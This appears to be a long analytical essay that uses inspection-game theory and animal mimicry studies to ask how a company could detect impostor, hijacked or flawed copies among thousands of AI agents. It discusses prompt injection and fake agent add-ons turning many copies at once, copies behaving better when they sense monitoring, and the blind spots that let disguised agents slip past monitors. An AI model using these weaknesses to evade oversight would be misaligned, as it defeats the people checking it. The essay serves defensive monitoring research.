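Suppose one of the company's 10,000 agents is an impostor that will do $50,000 of damage if nobody catches it, and an inspection catches it half the time. Inspecting all 10,000 agents then saves $25,000 on average, so the company breaks even at $2.50 per inspection. Inspecting them all is worthwhile at $1 per agent ($10,000 in total) but not at $10 per agent ($100,000). The formula's threshold is one impostor in 25,000 agents at $1 per inspection and one in 2,500 at $10.

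### Adding false alarms

Fearon assumes that inspections never produce false alarms, which is unrealistic for AI agents. Suppose an inspection wrongly condemns a cooperative copy with probability f, and each such mistake costs the company an amount a. Each inspection of a cooperative copy then costs an extra f × a on average, and the rule becomes

s > (d + fa) / (l(1 − p) + fa)

Inspecting all 10,000 agents at $1 each costs $10,000, and a false alarm rate of 1% would produce about 100 false alarms. If each false alarm costs $100, the total rises to about $20,000, still less than the $25,000 saved. If each costs $200, the total is about $30,000 and the company should not inspect. So a fairly small number of mistakes can cost more than the inspections themselves. When inspection is free (d = 0), the rule reduces to the threshold formula for a fixed base rate, with (1 − p) / f as the likelihood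 ratio.

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) obtains an expression of the same form for a game between an AI model that answers questions and an auditor that may check the answers. In equilibrium, the share of misaligned answers equals (audit cost + false-alarm cost) / (reward for a catch + false-alarm cost). The reward for a catch corresponds to l(1 − p), and the false-alarm cost to fa.

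### Who determines the number of impostors

The number of outsiders who try to pass as insiders depends on how often the detector inspects, and the detector's best inspection rate depends on that number. Fearon therefore looked for equilibria, in which neither side would gain by changing its behaviour. Each set of costs and payoffs leads to one of three equilibria.

| Equilibrium | When it occurs | Who tries | Share of mimics |
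|---|---|---|---|
| No inspection | The share stays below the threshold even when nobody inspects | Every outsider whose effort costs less than v | Depends on the outsiders |
| Partial inspection | The share would be above the threshold without inspection and below it with full inspection | Outsiders whose effort costs less than a cut-off | Exactly d / (l(1 − p)) |
| Full inspection | The share stays above the threshold even when the detector inspects everyone | Outsiders whose effort costs less than pv − (1 − p)c | Depends on the outsiders |

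Under partial inspection, the share of mimics depends on the detector's costs and accuracy, not on how much the mimics want to pass. If the share rose above the threshold, the benefit of each inspection would exceed its cost, so the detector would inspect more and some outsiders would give up. If it fell below the threshold, the detector would inspect less and more outsiders would try to pass.

Suppose an impostor gains $10,000 by getting through and loses $40,000 if caught, and an attempt costs $1,000 for the outsider who finds it only just worth trying. With $1 inspections and no false alarms, the company inspects 36% of its agents in equilibrium, and one agent in 25,000 is an impostor. If the prize doubles to $20,000, the company has to inspect 63% of its agents, but the share of impostors stays the same. If a missed impostor instead does twice as much damage, the share halves.

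Higher penalties likewise reduce the amount of inspection but do not change the share of mimics. Tsebelis had made the same argument about crime, and Weissing and Ostrom (1991) replied that it holds in only some games. Even in Fearon's own model, a higher penalty discourages some outsiders under full inspection.

Fearon suggests that the model may explain why few Tutsis apparently tried to pass as Hutus during the 1994 genocide in Rwanda. The killers cared so much about finding Tutsis, and were so well able to, that the model predicts a very small share of mimics. But he calls the rarity of such attempts "a stylized fact at best". The model fits tax audits less well. The American authorities audited about one return in 130, and at that rate taxpayers would be indifferent between cheating and honesty only if they thought getting caught was about 130 times as bad as cheating was profitable.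 Fearon also believes that additional audits would bring in much more than they cost, which should not be true in the partial-inspection equilibrium unless audits also have political drawbacks.

A detector can do better than this equilibrium if it can commit to an inspection rate in advance. In the example with the $10,000 prize, missed impostors and inspections together cost the company an average of $2 per agent, or $20,000 for 10,000 agents. If it commits to inspecting every agent, no outsider has a reason to try, and the company spends only $10,000. Fearon compares only full inspection with case-by-case decisions, but committing to inspect slightly more than 40% of agents would also deter everyone and cost about $4,000. The commitment must be binding because inspectors will soon find nothing, and the company will be tempted to stop paying for them.

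The calculation assumes that attackers know about the policy and believe it. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) derives optimal audit policies with this kind of commitment against strategic agents, but it leaves finite numbers of agents and unreliable checks as open problems, and the company's problem involves both.

### Whether the two sides settle down

An equilibrium is useful as a prediction only if the two sides can reach it. Fearon simulated a detector that inspects more after finding too many outsiders trying to pass and less after finding too few, while outsiders respond to the previous period's inspection rate. In the calculated equilibrium for his example, 37.5% of outsiders try to pass and the detector inspects about 21% of the people it meets. The simulation reached this equilibrium quickly, though larger adjustments by the detector made it overshoot and oscillate.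 It fails to settle if the adjustments are so large that the detector alternates between inspecting everyone and inspecting no one.

Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, found less stable behaviour in a similar game between citizens and police inspectors. Each player sometimes copies a peer with a higher payoff instead of calculating the best response. In very large populations, crime and inspection rise and fall in endless cycles around the equilibrium. In finite populations, chance eventually leads everyone in each group to make the same choice. Severe penalties then do suppress crime, as do penalties only slightly larger than the gain from a crime. Crime is most likely to take over when penalties are in between.

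Their result for very small inspection forces is the most relevant to a company with 10,000 agents and a few inspectors. In this case, penalties don't affect the outcome, which depends on how common crime is at the start. If crime starts below the level at which inspection is profitable, the inspectors lose money. Because there are so few of them, they all stop inspecting before crime has had time to increase, and crime then spreads unchecked to the whole population. If crime starts above that level, it dies out.

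This outcome depends on an assumption that need not hold for a company. The simulated inspectors only copy one another, so once all of them have stopped inspecting, none can start again. A company can resume inspections whenever it likes, but it is less likely to notice that it needs to if it has stopped inspecting altogether.

### Rare and common mimics in nature

Natural selection affects mimicry in nature much as deliberate choices about whether to deceive would. Rare mimics survive and multiply because predators have learned to avoid the pattern they copy, but as mimics become more common, that protection weakens. Biologists call this negative frequency dependence.

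Finkbeiner, Salazar and colleagues (2018), in *Frequency dependence shapes the adaptive landscape of imperfect Batesian mimicry*, tested how predators respond to mimics, using two tropical butterflies. *Adelpha serpa*, which is probably edible, closely resembles *Adelpha iphiclus*, which is probably toxic. At one site in Costa Rica and one in Ecuador, they set out 500 paper butterflies of each species, with soft bodies that showed beak marks. In Costa Rica, where the real species are about equally common, birds attacked 56 paper *A. serpa* and 30 paper *A. iphiclus*. In Ecuador, where real *A. serpa* are much rarer, birds attacked 9 and 10.

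The paper butterflies were equally numerous at both sites, so the difference could reflect what birds had learned from real butterflies. However, the sites may differ in other ways. The two species were also attacked only 19 times in Ecuador, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference there.

In *Frequency-dependent Batesian mimicry maintains colour polymorphism in a sea snake population* (2022), Shine, Brown and Goiran looked for the other half of the feedback, the change in mimic numbers. They surveyed a harmless sea snake in New Caledonia every year for 18 years and recorded 1,427 individuals. Most were black, but some had bands like those of venomous snakes in the same bays. A colour form's share tended to fall after years when it was unusually common.

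The theory predicts that pattern, but it is weak evidence for mimicry. The researchers caught about half of the resident snakes each year, and an unusually high count in an incomplete sample tends to be followed by a lower one even if nothing has changed. Black snakes, which don't mimic a venomous species, showed the same pattern. Among snakes large enough to mark, the colour forms survived equally well, so any protection would have to benefit mainly newborns.

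At Wicken Fen, reed warblers responded to a decline in cuckoos by relaxing their defences. This should have helped the remaining cuckoos, but they kept declining. Thorogood and Davies note that cuckoo numbers fell by 56% across England between 1994 and 2008, so the cause was probably something other than the local warblers. The number of impostors may likewise depend mostly on things the detector does not control.

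*Predator decision‐making shapes the dynamics and stability of mimicry systems* (Sun and Ke, 2026) starts from a basic ecological model in which a predator's ability to tell two prey types apart stays the same however often it meets each one. It then lets their relative abundance affect how similar they appear to the predator. Mimics were most numerous, and the populations most stable, when the resemblance was only moderately good, while very close resemblance was destabilising. When recognition depended on abundance, predators attacked poor mimics less often, which made the system more stable still.

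Copies of an AI model do not breed, so these population results do not carry over directly, but the assumption about recognition could. A detector that has seen thousands of cooperative copies and hardly any defectors may have a poor idea of what a defector looks like, which in Fearon's terms means a high p. Casey and colleagues point out a slower change in the opposite direction, in which selection favours predators that discriminate better when there are many mimics. Fearon's model does not include this change because it keeps p constant.

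The number of predators can also change. *The Effect of Predator Population Dynamics on Batesian Mimicry Complexes* (Kikuchi, Barfield and colleagues, 2022) reports that a larger supply of other prey can hurt mimics by supporting more predators. Traditional models predict that it helps mimics, since well-fed predators have less reason to risk a toxic meal. Similarly, a company may employ more monitors because its agents make many ordinary errors, and those monitors could also catch a rare impostor. Looking for impostors would then add little cost, even if a dedicated search would not be worth the money.

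### Attackers who choose and copies that do not

Fearon's game fits an outsider who chooses whether to pose as a copy. It also fits an attacker who plants malicious text for a genuine copy to read. The copy does not choose to defect, but the attacker chooses whether to plant the text and can weigh the likely gain against the effort and the chance of failure.

Many such attackers have little to lose, because they are anonymous or live beyond the reach of the law. If c is zero in the earlier example, an attacker whose agent is sure to be inspected still gains $5,000 on average, so any attack that costs less than that is worth trying. With enough attackers of this kind, the company ends up inspecting everyone, and the number of impostors again depends on the attackers. Improving the inspections would then help more than adding to them. Lowering p from 0.5 to 0.1 cuts the attacker's average gain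 to $1,000. The company could also make failure more expensive, for example by demanding a deposit.

Another difficulty is that the detector doesn't know p. Successful mimics usually leave no trace, and Fearon suspects that detectors therefore tend to overestimate their ability. In principle, the company doesn't need to know p, because it can record how many impostors it catches per inspection and keep inspecting while that rate times l exceeds d. But if only one agent in 10,000 is an impostor, the company would catch too few to estimate the rate reliably.

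The game does not describe a copy that defects because of a flaw. If a flaw makes one copy in 10,000 defect, that rate stays the same however much the detector inspects. The detector can still use the inspection rule to decide whether a check is worth its cost, but the share of defectors does not move towards the threshold. At $10 per inspection, for example, impostors would increase to about four among the 10,000 agents if enough attackers were interested, while the flaw would still affect only one.

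Developers can create this kind of feedback during training, when a model's weights change in response to results. Agarwal and colleagues trained one small coding model to solve problems while another audited its solutions. At the start, the solver gave wrong solutions to 62% of problems. Training with fixed rewards left the figure at about 60%, but it fell to 29% when the training program kept adjusting the rewards for both models. The solver also learned to decline problems. The researchers ran each method only once. During deployment, the copies' weights are fixed, so they cannot learn from inspections in this way. A copy could still respond by behaving better when it recognised signs of monitoring in its context, and its conduct would then depend partly on how visible the inspections were.

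### One exploit, many copies

In Fearon's game, each outsider decides separately, so the share of mimics changes gradually and the detector has time to adjust. Copies of one model, however, can all defect at once. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) describes a shared model as a "common factor" in the statistical sense, because a jailbreak, faulty update or prompt injection that works on one agent can affect every agent at the same time. Adding more copies therefore does not average out this risk.

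Shared inputs have the same effect. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) gives the example of a fabricated headline in a widely used news feed, which would reach almost every trading agent at once. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) describes a demonstration in which a security firm's harmless fake add-on reportedly reached 26,000 agents.

An average share of one impostor in 10,000 could therefore mean one defecting copy every day, or an exploit that turns all 10,000 copies on one day in 10,000. Fearon's rule uses only the average, so at $1 per inspection it implies in both cases that the company should check every copy every day. Against the mass exploit, nearly all of that money would be wasted. If each inspection independently catches a turned copy half the time, checking ten copies a day costs $10 and would miss the exploit only about once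 in 1,000 times.

But those inspections may not be independent, because identical copies that have read the same malicious text may all pass the same test. Checking more of them would then not lower the chance of missing the exploit, which would stay at 50%. If each turned copy does $50,000 of damage, the loss would be $500 million. A detector that adjusts its inspection rate after each period, as Fearon's does, would react too late.

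Correlation also makes attacks more attractive. Spending $1 million to develop an exploit is not worthwhile if it wins $10,000 from a single copy, but the same exploit costs only $100 per copy when used against 10,000 copies. A large uniform deployment can therefore attract attackers whom separate decisions, as in Fearon, would keep out.

Using several models reduces the problem, but perhaps less than expected. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that even separately developed models may share vulnerabilities. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* cites a comparison of more than 350 language models in which, on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* shows mathematically that some common risk can remain even if every agent runs a different model and faces independent shocks,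 because the agents' responsiveness can vary with their shared environment.

Compromised agents can also compromise others. The same paper recommends separating groups of agents and varying their models to keep the branching ratio, the average number of other agents that each compromised agent compromises, below 1. If the ratio is 0.6, an attack on one copy eventually affects about 2.5 copies, including the original, and dies out. If it is above 1, the attack can spread through much of the deployment. Attacks can spread by technical routes, such as shared credentials, or by one agent persuading another, and the paper proves that under certain conditions the contributions of the two add up. A company that measured 0.6 for the technical routes would think itself safe, but if persuasion contributed another 0.5, the total would be 1.1.

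## Does it help that all the other agents are identical?

When all the copies are identical, one exploit can make them all defect at once, but a lone defector may be easier to find. If 9,999 copies would all do the same thing in the same situation, the one that does something else should stand out. However, uniformity also makes it easier for an outsider to pass as a copy, because it only has to imitate one kind of agent.

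### How alike the copies are

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes individual agents as "low variance", meaning that they often act alike where people would act differently. In one experiment, 30 agents running the same model started building a game together, and 18 of them gave their branch (a separate line of changes to the shared code) the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no guidance on subject, several agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a group of agents each to make something impressive, over half chose one of two kinds of program. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but everyone loses if all defect, the agents settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time.

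Anthropic picked these cases to illustrate a risk, and it expects more variety in ordinary use, where agents have different backgrounds. Even in the first experiment, 12 of the 30 agents didn't choose the usual branch name. A detector that flagged those 12 would have had a false alarm rate of 40%.

Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) measured the similarity more systematically in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*. They collected 50 answers from each of 23 models to each of 390 open-ended prompts and scored how close the answers were in meaning, with a maximum score of 1. The average score was 0.857 for two answers from the same model, 0.750 for answers from two different models, and 0.657 for answers from two different people.

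Such scores mean little without a comparison. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that 81% of pairs of answers from the same model scored above 0.7, even with settings intended to increase variety. But *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that answers to the same prompt typically score 0.70 to 0.72 even when they express different ideas. Much of the similarity therefore comes from answering the same question. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues still found some similarity after allowing for this, and Davey and colleagues' comparison with human answers also suggests that the shared question doesn't explain all of it. Copies of one model are more alike than different models or different people, but they are not interchangeable.

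### Comparing copies on the same input

The detector can use this similarity as a test by giving several fresh copies everything the suspect copy had in front of it and comparing their actions with the suspect's. An action that the fresh copies rarely take is evidence against the suspect.

If cooperative copies depart from the usual action 40% of the time, as with the branch names, a departure can have a likelihood ratio of at most 2.5 (1 / 0.4). If they depart 1% of the time, the maximum is 100, still far below the 9,999 the company needs when both mistakes are equally bad. The detector therefore has to consider what the unusual action was. Switching off a log would be strong evidence if a cooperative copy did so only once in 100,000 runs, but the company could not establish a rate that low from a few replays.

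The result also depends on which part of the behaviour the detector compares. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender. On a scale from 0 to 1, the order in which the agents used their tools had an average similarity of 0.87. The details they gave the tools, such as dates and search terms, scored 0.69, and the final written answers matched exactly less than 5% of the time. A detector should therefore compare actions rather than wording. But the order of tools alone would not reveal a copy that sends customer data to an outsider by using the usual email tool with a different address. In Yagubyan's experiment, which included no defecting agents, the variation in details was mostly harmless.

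Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, gave four models 200 research questions ten times each and found an average of 2.3 to 4.2 different sequences of actions per question, depending on the model. Some of these differences are trivial, because a single extra step makes two otherwise identical sequences count as different. *GraphACM* (2026) therefore proposes comparing what agents do at equivalent points in a task. A copy that departs from the others may also just have a hard assignment. In Mehta's experiment, the models were right 82% to 87% of the time on questions where they used at most two sequences, and 41% to 65% of the time where they used four or more.

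In ordinary work, copies have different assignments, so the company can't simply compare each copy with the others. It has to replay the suspect's task, and three replays cost about three times as much as the original run. The replays also need simulated tools so that they don't repeat real actions, such as sending an email. Vague assignments weaken the comparison. In Yagubyan's experiment, the similarity of the details fell from 0.72 for clear requests to 0.52 for ambiguous ones.

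Replay has a more serious problem with a copy that defected because of something it read. If the copy read a web page with hidden instructions, an exact replay includes that page and may make the fresh copies defect too, so their behavior would match the suspect's. If the detector leaves the page out and the fresh copies behave differently, the difference shows that the page affected the suspect's behavior, but not whether the page was malicious or just informative. Exact replay works better for a copy with altered weights, because the fresh copies don't share the alteration.

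### One appearance to imitate

Variety can protect against impostors that look right, as it does for the fork-tailed drongo, a bird whose nests the African cuckoo parasitises. In *When perfection isn't enough*, Lund, Dixit and colleagues (2023) found cuckoo eggs in 17.3% of 196 drongo nests in southern Zambia over four seasons, and probably missed some that the drongos had already thrown out. Drongo eggs range from white to reddish brown and may be plain, speckled or blotched, but each female lays one type all her life. Biologists call such a feature a signature. It differs between individuals and stays constant within each, so a mimic cannot match every individual's.

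Cuckoo eggs vary over the same range as drongo eggs, and Lund and colleagues first measured how well the two populations match. According to a model of bird vision, the average colours of the two species' eggs were too close for a drongo to tell apart. Their patterns differed clearly on only one of four measures, which combined how much of the shell the markings covered and how they were spread. A statistical classifier assigned 65.0% of cuckoo eggs and 67.1% of drongo eggs to the right species, where guessing would give 50%. For the cuckoo finch and the prinia, whose eggs match less well, the figures were 87.2% and 72.7%.

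The researchers then ran 114 experiments in which they swapped one of a drongo's eggs for an egg from another drongo's nest, to stand in for a cuckoo egg. Within four days, the drongos had rejected 76 of the foreign eggs and accepted 38. The researchers had chosen similar eggs where they could. With randomly chosen eggs, they estimate that the drongos would have accepted only about ten. In six experiments, a drongo threw out one of its own eggs, either instead of the foreign one or along with it.

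An overall difference combining five measures of pattern predicted the drongos' decisions best, and no single feature explained them well. That makes sense if the two species' eggs match on average, because the feature that distinguishes a foreign egg would then vary from nest to nest.

Finally, the researchers simulated how often drongos would reject real cuckoo eggs. They paired a random cuckoo egg with a random drongo egg 1,000 times and used the results of the field experiments to predict whether the drongo would reject the cuckoo egg. The predicted rejection rate was 93.7%. When they repeated the calculation for imaginary populations in which every cuckoo laid the average cuckoo egg and every drongo laid the average drongo egg, the predicted rate fell to 35.9%.

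Both figures are predictions based on only 28 cuckoo eggs, not observed rejection rates. The rule the researchers fitted to the experiments explained about 30% of the variation in the drongos' decisions. Lund and colleagues advise caution about the exact values but consider the comparison between the two populations robust. The second prediction assumes that drongos in a uniform population would use the same rule, although they might have evolved a different one.

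A company with 10,000 identical copies is like the imaginary uniform drongos. An outsider can learn how one copy writes and works and then pass for any of them. The outsider may not even need to imitate them, because it can often rent the same model, or download it if the developer has published the weights. The drongo experiments cover this case too, because the planted eggs were genuine drongo eggs in the wrong nest, and the birds still rejected two thirds of them.

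### A remembered template or the odd one out

A bird can recognise a foreign egg by comparing it with a remembered template of its own eggs, or by picking the egg that differs from the rest. Picking the odd one out requires no memory, but it works only if the impostors are in the minority. *Visual discrimination of polymorphic nestlings in a cuckoo-host system* gives the example of the fan-tailed gerygone, which lays two eggs on average. The cuckoo usually removes one before laying its own, so the nest holds one of each and neither is the odd one out. The gerygone's own chicks also come in two forms, so a parent that rejected the odd one out might throw out its own young.

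Variation among a bird's own eggs can have a similar effect. *Experimental Shifts in Intraclutch Egg Color Variation Do Not Affect Egg Rejection* describes an earlier experiment in which great reed warblers rejected fewer foreign eggs after researchers dyed the clutch to make it more varied. The same manipulation made no difference in the paper's own experiment, which used a host species whose parasite does not mimic its eggs.

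A template avoids these problems, but the bird has to acquire it. In *Naïve hosts of avian brood parasites accept foreign eggs*, Moskát, Bán and Hauber (2014) put a foreign egg in great reed warblers' nests before the birds started laying and again when they had five eggs. Seven of the eight first-time breeders accepted the foreign egg both times. The 11 older birds rejected it more often, especially in the second test. This fits the idea that young birds have yet to learn what their own eggs look like, but older birds may also reject more because they have seen more cuckoos.

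Great reed warblers seem to use both a template of their own eggs and the odd-one-out rule. Moskát and colleagues cite earlier work in which the birds rejected poor imitations even after researchers had replaced all the birds' own eggs. The birds could do this only with a template. In another experiment, they threw out a single good imitation among poor ones, even though it looked most like their own eggs.

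The company's detector could make the same mistake. If an exploit made 6,000 of the 10,000 copies defect, a detector that looks for the minority would flag the 4,000 that were still cooperative. A single impostor among 10,000 copies is in the minority, but agents often work in small teams. In a team of three, two impostors would make the cooperative copy look like the deviant.

As a template, the company could record how the model behaves on a fixed set of tasks before deployment, then later give running copies the same tasks and compare their behavior with the record. This would work even if most copies had defected, provided they also misbehaved on the test tasks. But the record doesn't cover new kinds of task, and it goes out of date when the company updates the model. It would also be misleading if it came from a copy that was already compromised, much as a young bird might learn a cuckoo's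 egg as its own. The company can therefore use both rules, comparing copies with each other on unfamiliar tasks and using the template to check that the majority hasn't defected.

### Whether models recognise their own output

Copies would be convenient detectors of outsiders if they could recognize their own model's writing, but models asked directly have mostly failed to show this ability. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) asked ten models which of the ten had written a given text. The models were right about 10% to 11% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. For the longer texts, 97.7% of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, although these had written only 40% of the texts.

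Barkhordar and Thapa (2026), in *Style, Not Self*, tried the same with computer code. They asked five models whether they had written a given solution, and averaged each model's accuracy on its own code with its accuracy on other models' code. The averages ranged from 49% to 58%, where chance is 50%. When a model had to pick its own solution from a pair, its accuracy depended mainly on whether its solution was the longer one. Claude Haiku 4.5 was right 84% of the time against DeepSeek-V3, whose code is short, but only 32% of the time against GPT-5, whose code is long. After the researchers removed comments and standardised variable names, most of the results they retested were close to chance. A program trained to attribute code could still separate most pairs, so the code contained evidence of its author that the models were not using.

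Models react differently to their own text, and a monitoring program can measure the difference. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured how uncertain five models were about the next word while they read answers to the same 20 prompts. Every model was less uncertain when reading its own answers than when reading any other model's. The effect was almost absent in models with about 2 billion weights and strongest in those with about 70 billion. In another test, models could report when somebody had inserted text into their replies, so direct questions sometimes work.

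A company with access to the model's internal calculations could use this to detect an outsider running a different model, but not one running the same model, and probably not a turned copy. Altered instructions might have a small detectable effect, because uncertainty also rose when a model read text it had written in a different assigned character, such as a pirate. Asvin G. and Lindsey did not test whether this could reveal tampering.

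### Uniform behaviour and individual marks

Following the drongos' example, the company could give each copy a signature. It is better to use an unpredictable mark unrelated to how the copy does its work, and to keep the copies' behaviour uniform. If the copies worked in different ways, cooperative ones would differ from one another more often, and each difference would be weaker evidence of defection.

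*LLM Self-Recognition* (Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder, 2026) demonstrated one such mark. While a model writes, software adds a fixed random pattern of numbers to its internal calculations, which slightly shifts its wording. To identify the writer, the detector runs the text through the same model and uses a trained classifier to determine which pattern was present. The classifier was tested on two instances of the same model, each with its own pattern. On a 100-point scale that accounts for both kinds of error, it scored at least 99 for models with 8 billion weights and about 85 for a model with 1 billion. Accuracy fell as the number of instances grew.

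Ardoin and colleagues suggest that a larger deployment could combine patterns, although they did not test this. If each mark is defined by which of N patterns are present, there are 2^N possible marks. Fourteen patterns would give 16,384 marks, enough for 10,000 copies. But 61% of the marks would be in use, so an outsider that picked one at random would usually match some copy. With 30 patterns, the chance of a match falls to about one in 107,000.

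A mark also has to be hard to reproduce once someone has seen it. A cuckoo cannot repaint her egg to match a nest, but an attacker who collects enough of one copy's writing might learn to imitate its mark. Cryptographic keys are better here because a copy can prove it has a key without revealing it.

Like valid credentials, a mark of this kind does not expose a genuine copy that defects. In the scheme of Ardoin and colleagues, the software adds the pattern whatever the model is writing, so a copy hijacked by a malicious web page would still produce correctly marked text. If the company discovers a harmful act, however, it can use the mark to trace the act to a particular copy.

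### Flaws that all the copies share

If a flaw in the shared weights makes every copy do the same wrong thing, no copy stands out. In Mehta's experiment with four models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most consistent, and 61% of its errors were on questions where it nearly always took the same steps, so comparing its runs could miss them. For Llama 3.1 70B, the least consistent, the figure was 25%. Some of the answers counted as errors were correct but worded differently. Taking the most common of three answers instead of a single answer improved accuracy by at most two percentage points.

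Letting the copies discuss their answers does not make those answers independent either. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, put copies of one small model into teams of up to 30. On a hard multiple-choice test, the copies' first answers were almost all the same, with an agreement score of 0.97 out of 1. After debate, 30 copies produced no more variety than one. On maths problems, agreement between first answers was lower, at 0.51, but debate raised it to 0.78.

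A detector that runs the same model may have the same flaw. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim:

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap due to similar flaws. The same arithmetic applies when a detector checks a copy's judgement of whether an action is acceptable. Suppose the copy wrongly approves 10% of harmful actions. The table uses the average correlations that Gorbett and colleagues measured with one of their methods, 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families.

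| Detector | Correlation | Harmful actions the detector approves | Harmful actions both approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, identical errors | 1 | 10% | 10% |
| Same family | 0.36 | 10% | 4.2% |
| Different family | 0.26 | 10% | 3.3% |
| Independent errors | 0 | 10% | 1% |
| Same family, more accurate | 0.36 | 5% | 2.9% |

In this example, halving the detector's error rate helps more than switching to a detector from another model family. Measurements suggest that switching alone achieves little. Across 15 models, pairs from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, and pairs from different families both accepted 8.9%. With a second method of reading the models' judgements, the order reversed, to 8.4% and 8.9%. These models judged factual statements rather than the conduct of agents, so the percentages may not carry over to monitoring.

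Other studies have also found that different models make similar mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine about as informative as two independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' forecasting errors, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between people's. Using better models may not help, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models made more similar errors.

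Diversity can still help. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026), two agents with different models and assigned personas outperformed 16 identical agents. That result is about problem solving, though, and a pair that performs better overall may still share a particular flaw.

Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to find some shared errors without an outlier or a known right answer. They ask each model separately about a statement and its opposite, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, so two models that do this share an error. In the models' written answers, such contradictions accounted for 30% to 78% of the shared errors, depending on the data, after correcting for a tendency to say yes. The method misses models that accept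 the false statement and reject the true one, because their answers are consistent. A company could likewise ask its copies about pairs of actions where only one is acceptable, but copies that consistently preferred the harmful action would pass.

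## Which kinds of defection can a detector perceive?

A defecting copy may differ from the cooperative copies in ways that its detector cannot perceive. Biologists call a version of this problem imperfect mimicry. Some harmless snakes of the American tropics very closely resemble venomous coral snakes, but most coral snake mimics are only roughly similar. This is odd if natural selection rewards a better disguise.

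### Good enough to pass

*Imperfect Mimicry and the Limits of Natural Selection* (Kikuchi and Pfennig, 2013) reviews 11 explanations for why some mimics are imperfect. One is that the flaws are visible to humans but not to the predators that matter. Another is that the imitated species keeps evolving away from its mimics, which lag behind. A rough likeness may also be an advantage if the mimic lives among several dangerous species and resembles all of them a little. The explanation with the most support is relaxed selection, in which a mimic gains less from each further improvement as it gets closer to the species it imitates. However, biologists have studied only a few groups of mimics thoroughly enough to compare the explanations.

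The threshold formula implies relaxed selection. The table shows how often the best detector in the bell-curve model would catch one impostor among 10,000 copies for each remaining difference (d').

| Remaining difference (d') | Hit rate if a miss is as bad as a false alarm | Hit rate if a miss is 1,000 times as bad |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 38% | 92% |
| 3 | 6% | 77% |
| 2 | 0.02% | 44% |
| 1 | Practically 0 | 4% |

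If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the impostor gains a lot by reducing d' from 3 to 1, but removing the remaining difference would lower its risk by only four percentage points. If the two mistakes are equally bad, it can stop at a d' of 3. The disguise therefore has to be only as good as the detector's senses and the harm from each kind of mistake require. Kikuchi and Pfennig similarly predict that harmless mimics of dangerous animals should be more accurate where the mimics are common or nutritious, and less accurate where the imitated species is abundant or very dangerous.

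An attacker who builds a spoofed agent has little reason to keep improving the imitation once it passes current detectors, so the agent probably has flaws in features those detectors ignore. A company could find these flaws by measuring those features. A genuine copy following malicious instructions doesn't need to imitate a copy, but whoever wrote the instructions can choose how conspicuous its behaviour will be.

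### Weber's law

The same difference can also be easy to sense in one setting and hard to sense in another. Weber's law holds that a receiver judges the difference between two stimuli relative to their size. *Why and how to apply Weber's Law to coevolution and mimicry* (Dixit, Caves and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a parasite's egg with one more spot than the host's own eggs. If the host's eggs have five spots each, the parasite's egg has 20% more. If they have 20, it has only 5% more and is harder to recognise. Hosts should therefore do better with few spots on their eggs, and parasites with many.

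The law also predicts that an imperfect mimic is safer with slightly too much of a feature than slightly too little. If the imitated type has three spots and the receiver compares the larger number with the smaller, a mimic with two spots differs by 50% (3 against 2), while a mimic with four differs by only 33% (4 against 3). Scarlet kingsnakes do have more red than the venomous coral snakes they mimic, but Dixit and colleagues caution that nobody has established whether predators judge the red area this way. The law does not apply to some receivers, which respond to absolute differences or sort stimuli into categories.

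No one seems to have published a test of whether detectors of AI agents follow Weber's law. The nearest work, *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026), examines whether language models represent magnitudes internally on a compressed scale, as many animals do. Even if they do, a model monitoring other agents might not overlook small excesses in their behaviour. A simple program that counts events does not follow Weber's law, because it can distinguish 10,001 from 10,000 as easily as 6 from 5.

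But chance variation can produce a similar effect. Suppose cooperative copies send an average of 100 emails a day. If the emails are independent events, the standard deviation is about 10, so a copy that sends 30 extra emails is three standard deviations above average. If the average is 10,000 emails, the standard deviation is about 100, and 30 extra emails are only 0.3 standard deviations. A company could use the strategy of the host with few spots by giving each copy a narrow job that involves little legitimate activity of the risky kind.

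### What the detector needs to see

Evidence of defection can appear in several places, some much harder to observe than others. The table starts with the evidence that requires the least access.

| Evidence | What the detector needs | Defection that could show there |
|---|---|---|
| Words | The agent's messages | It asks a teammate for a password |
| Words compared with acts | Its messages and a log of its actions | It promises to run a test and does not |
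| Role | The actions and assignments of several agents | It edits files that belong to another copy's job |
| Team progress | A record of the whole task over time | Work slows down, though no single step looks wrong |
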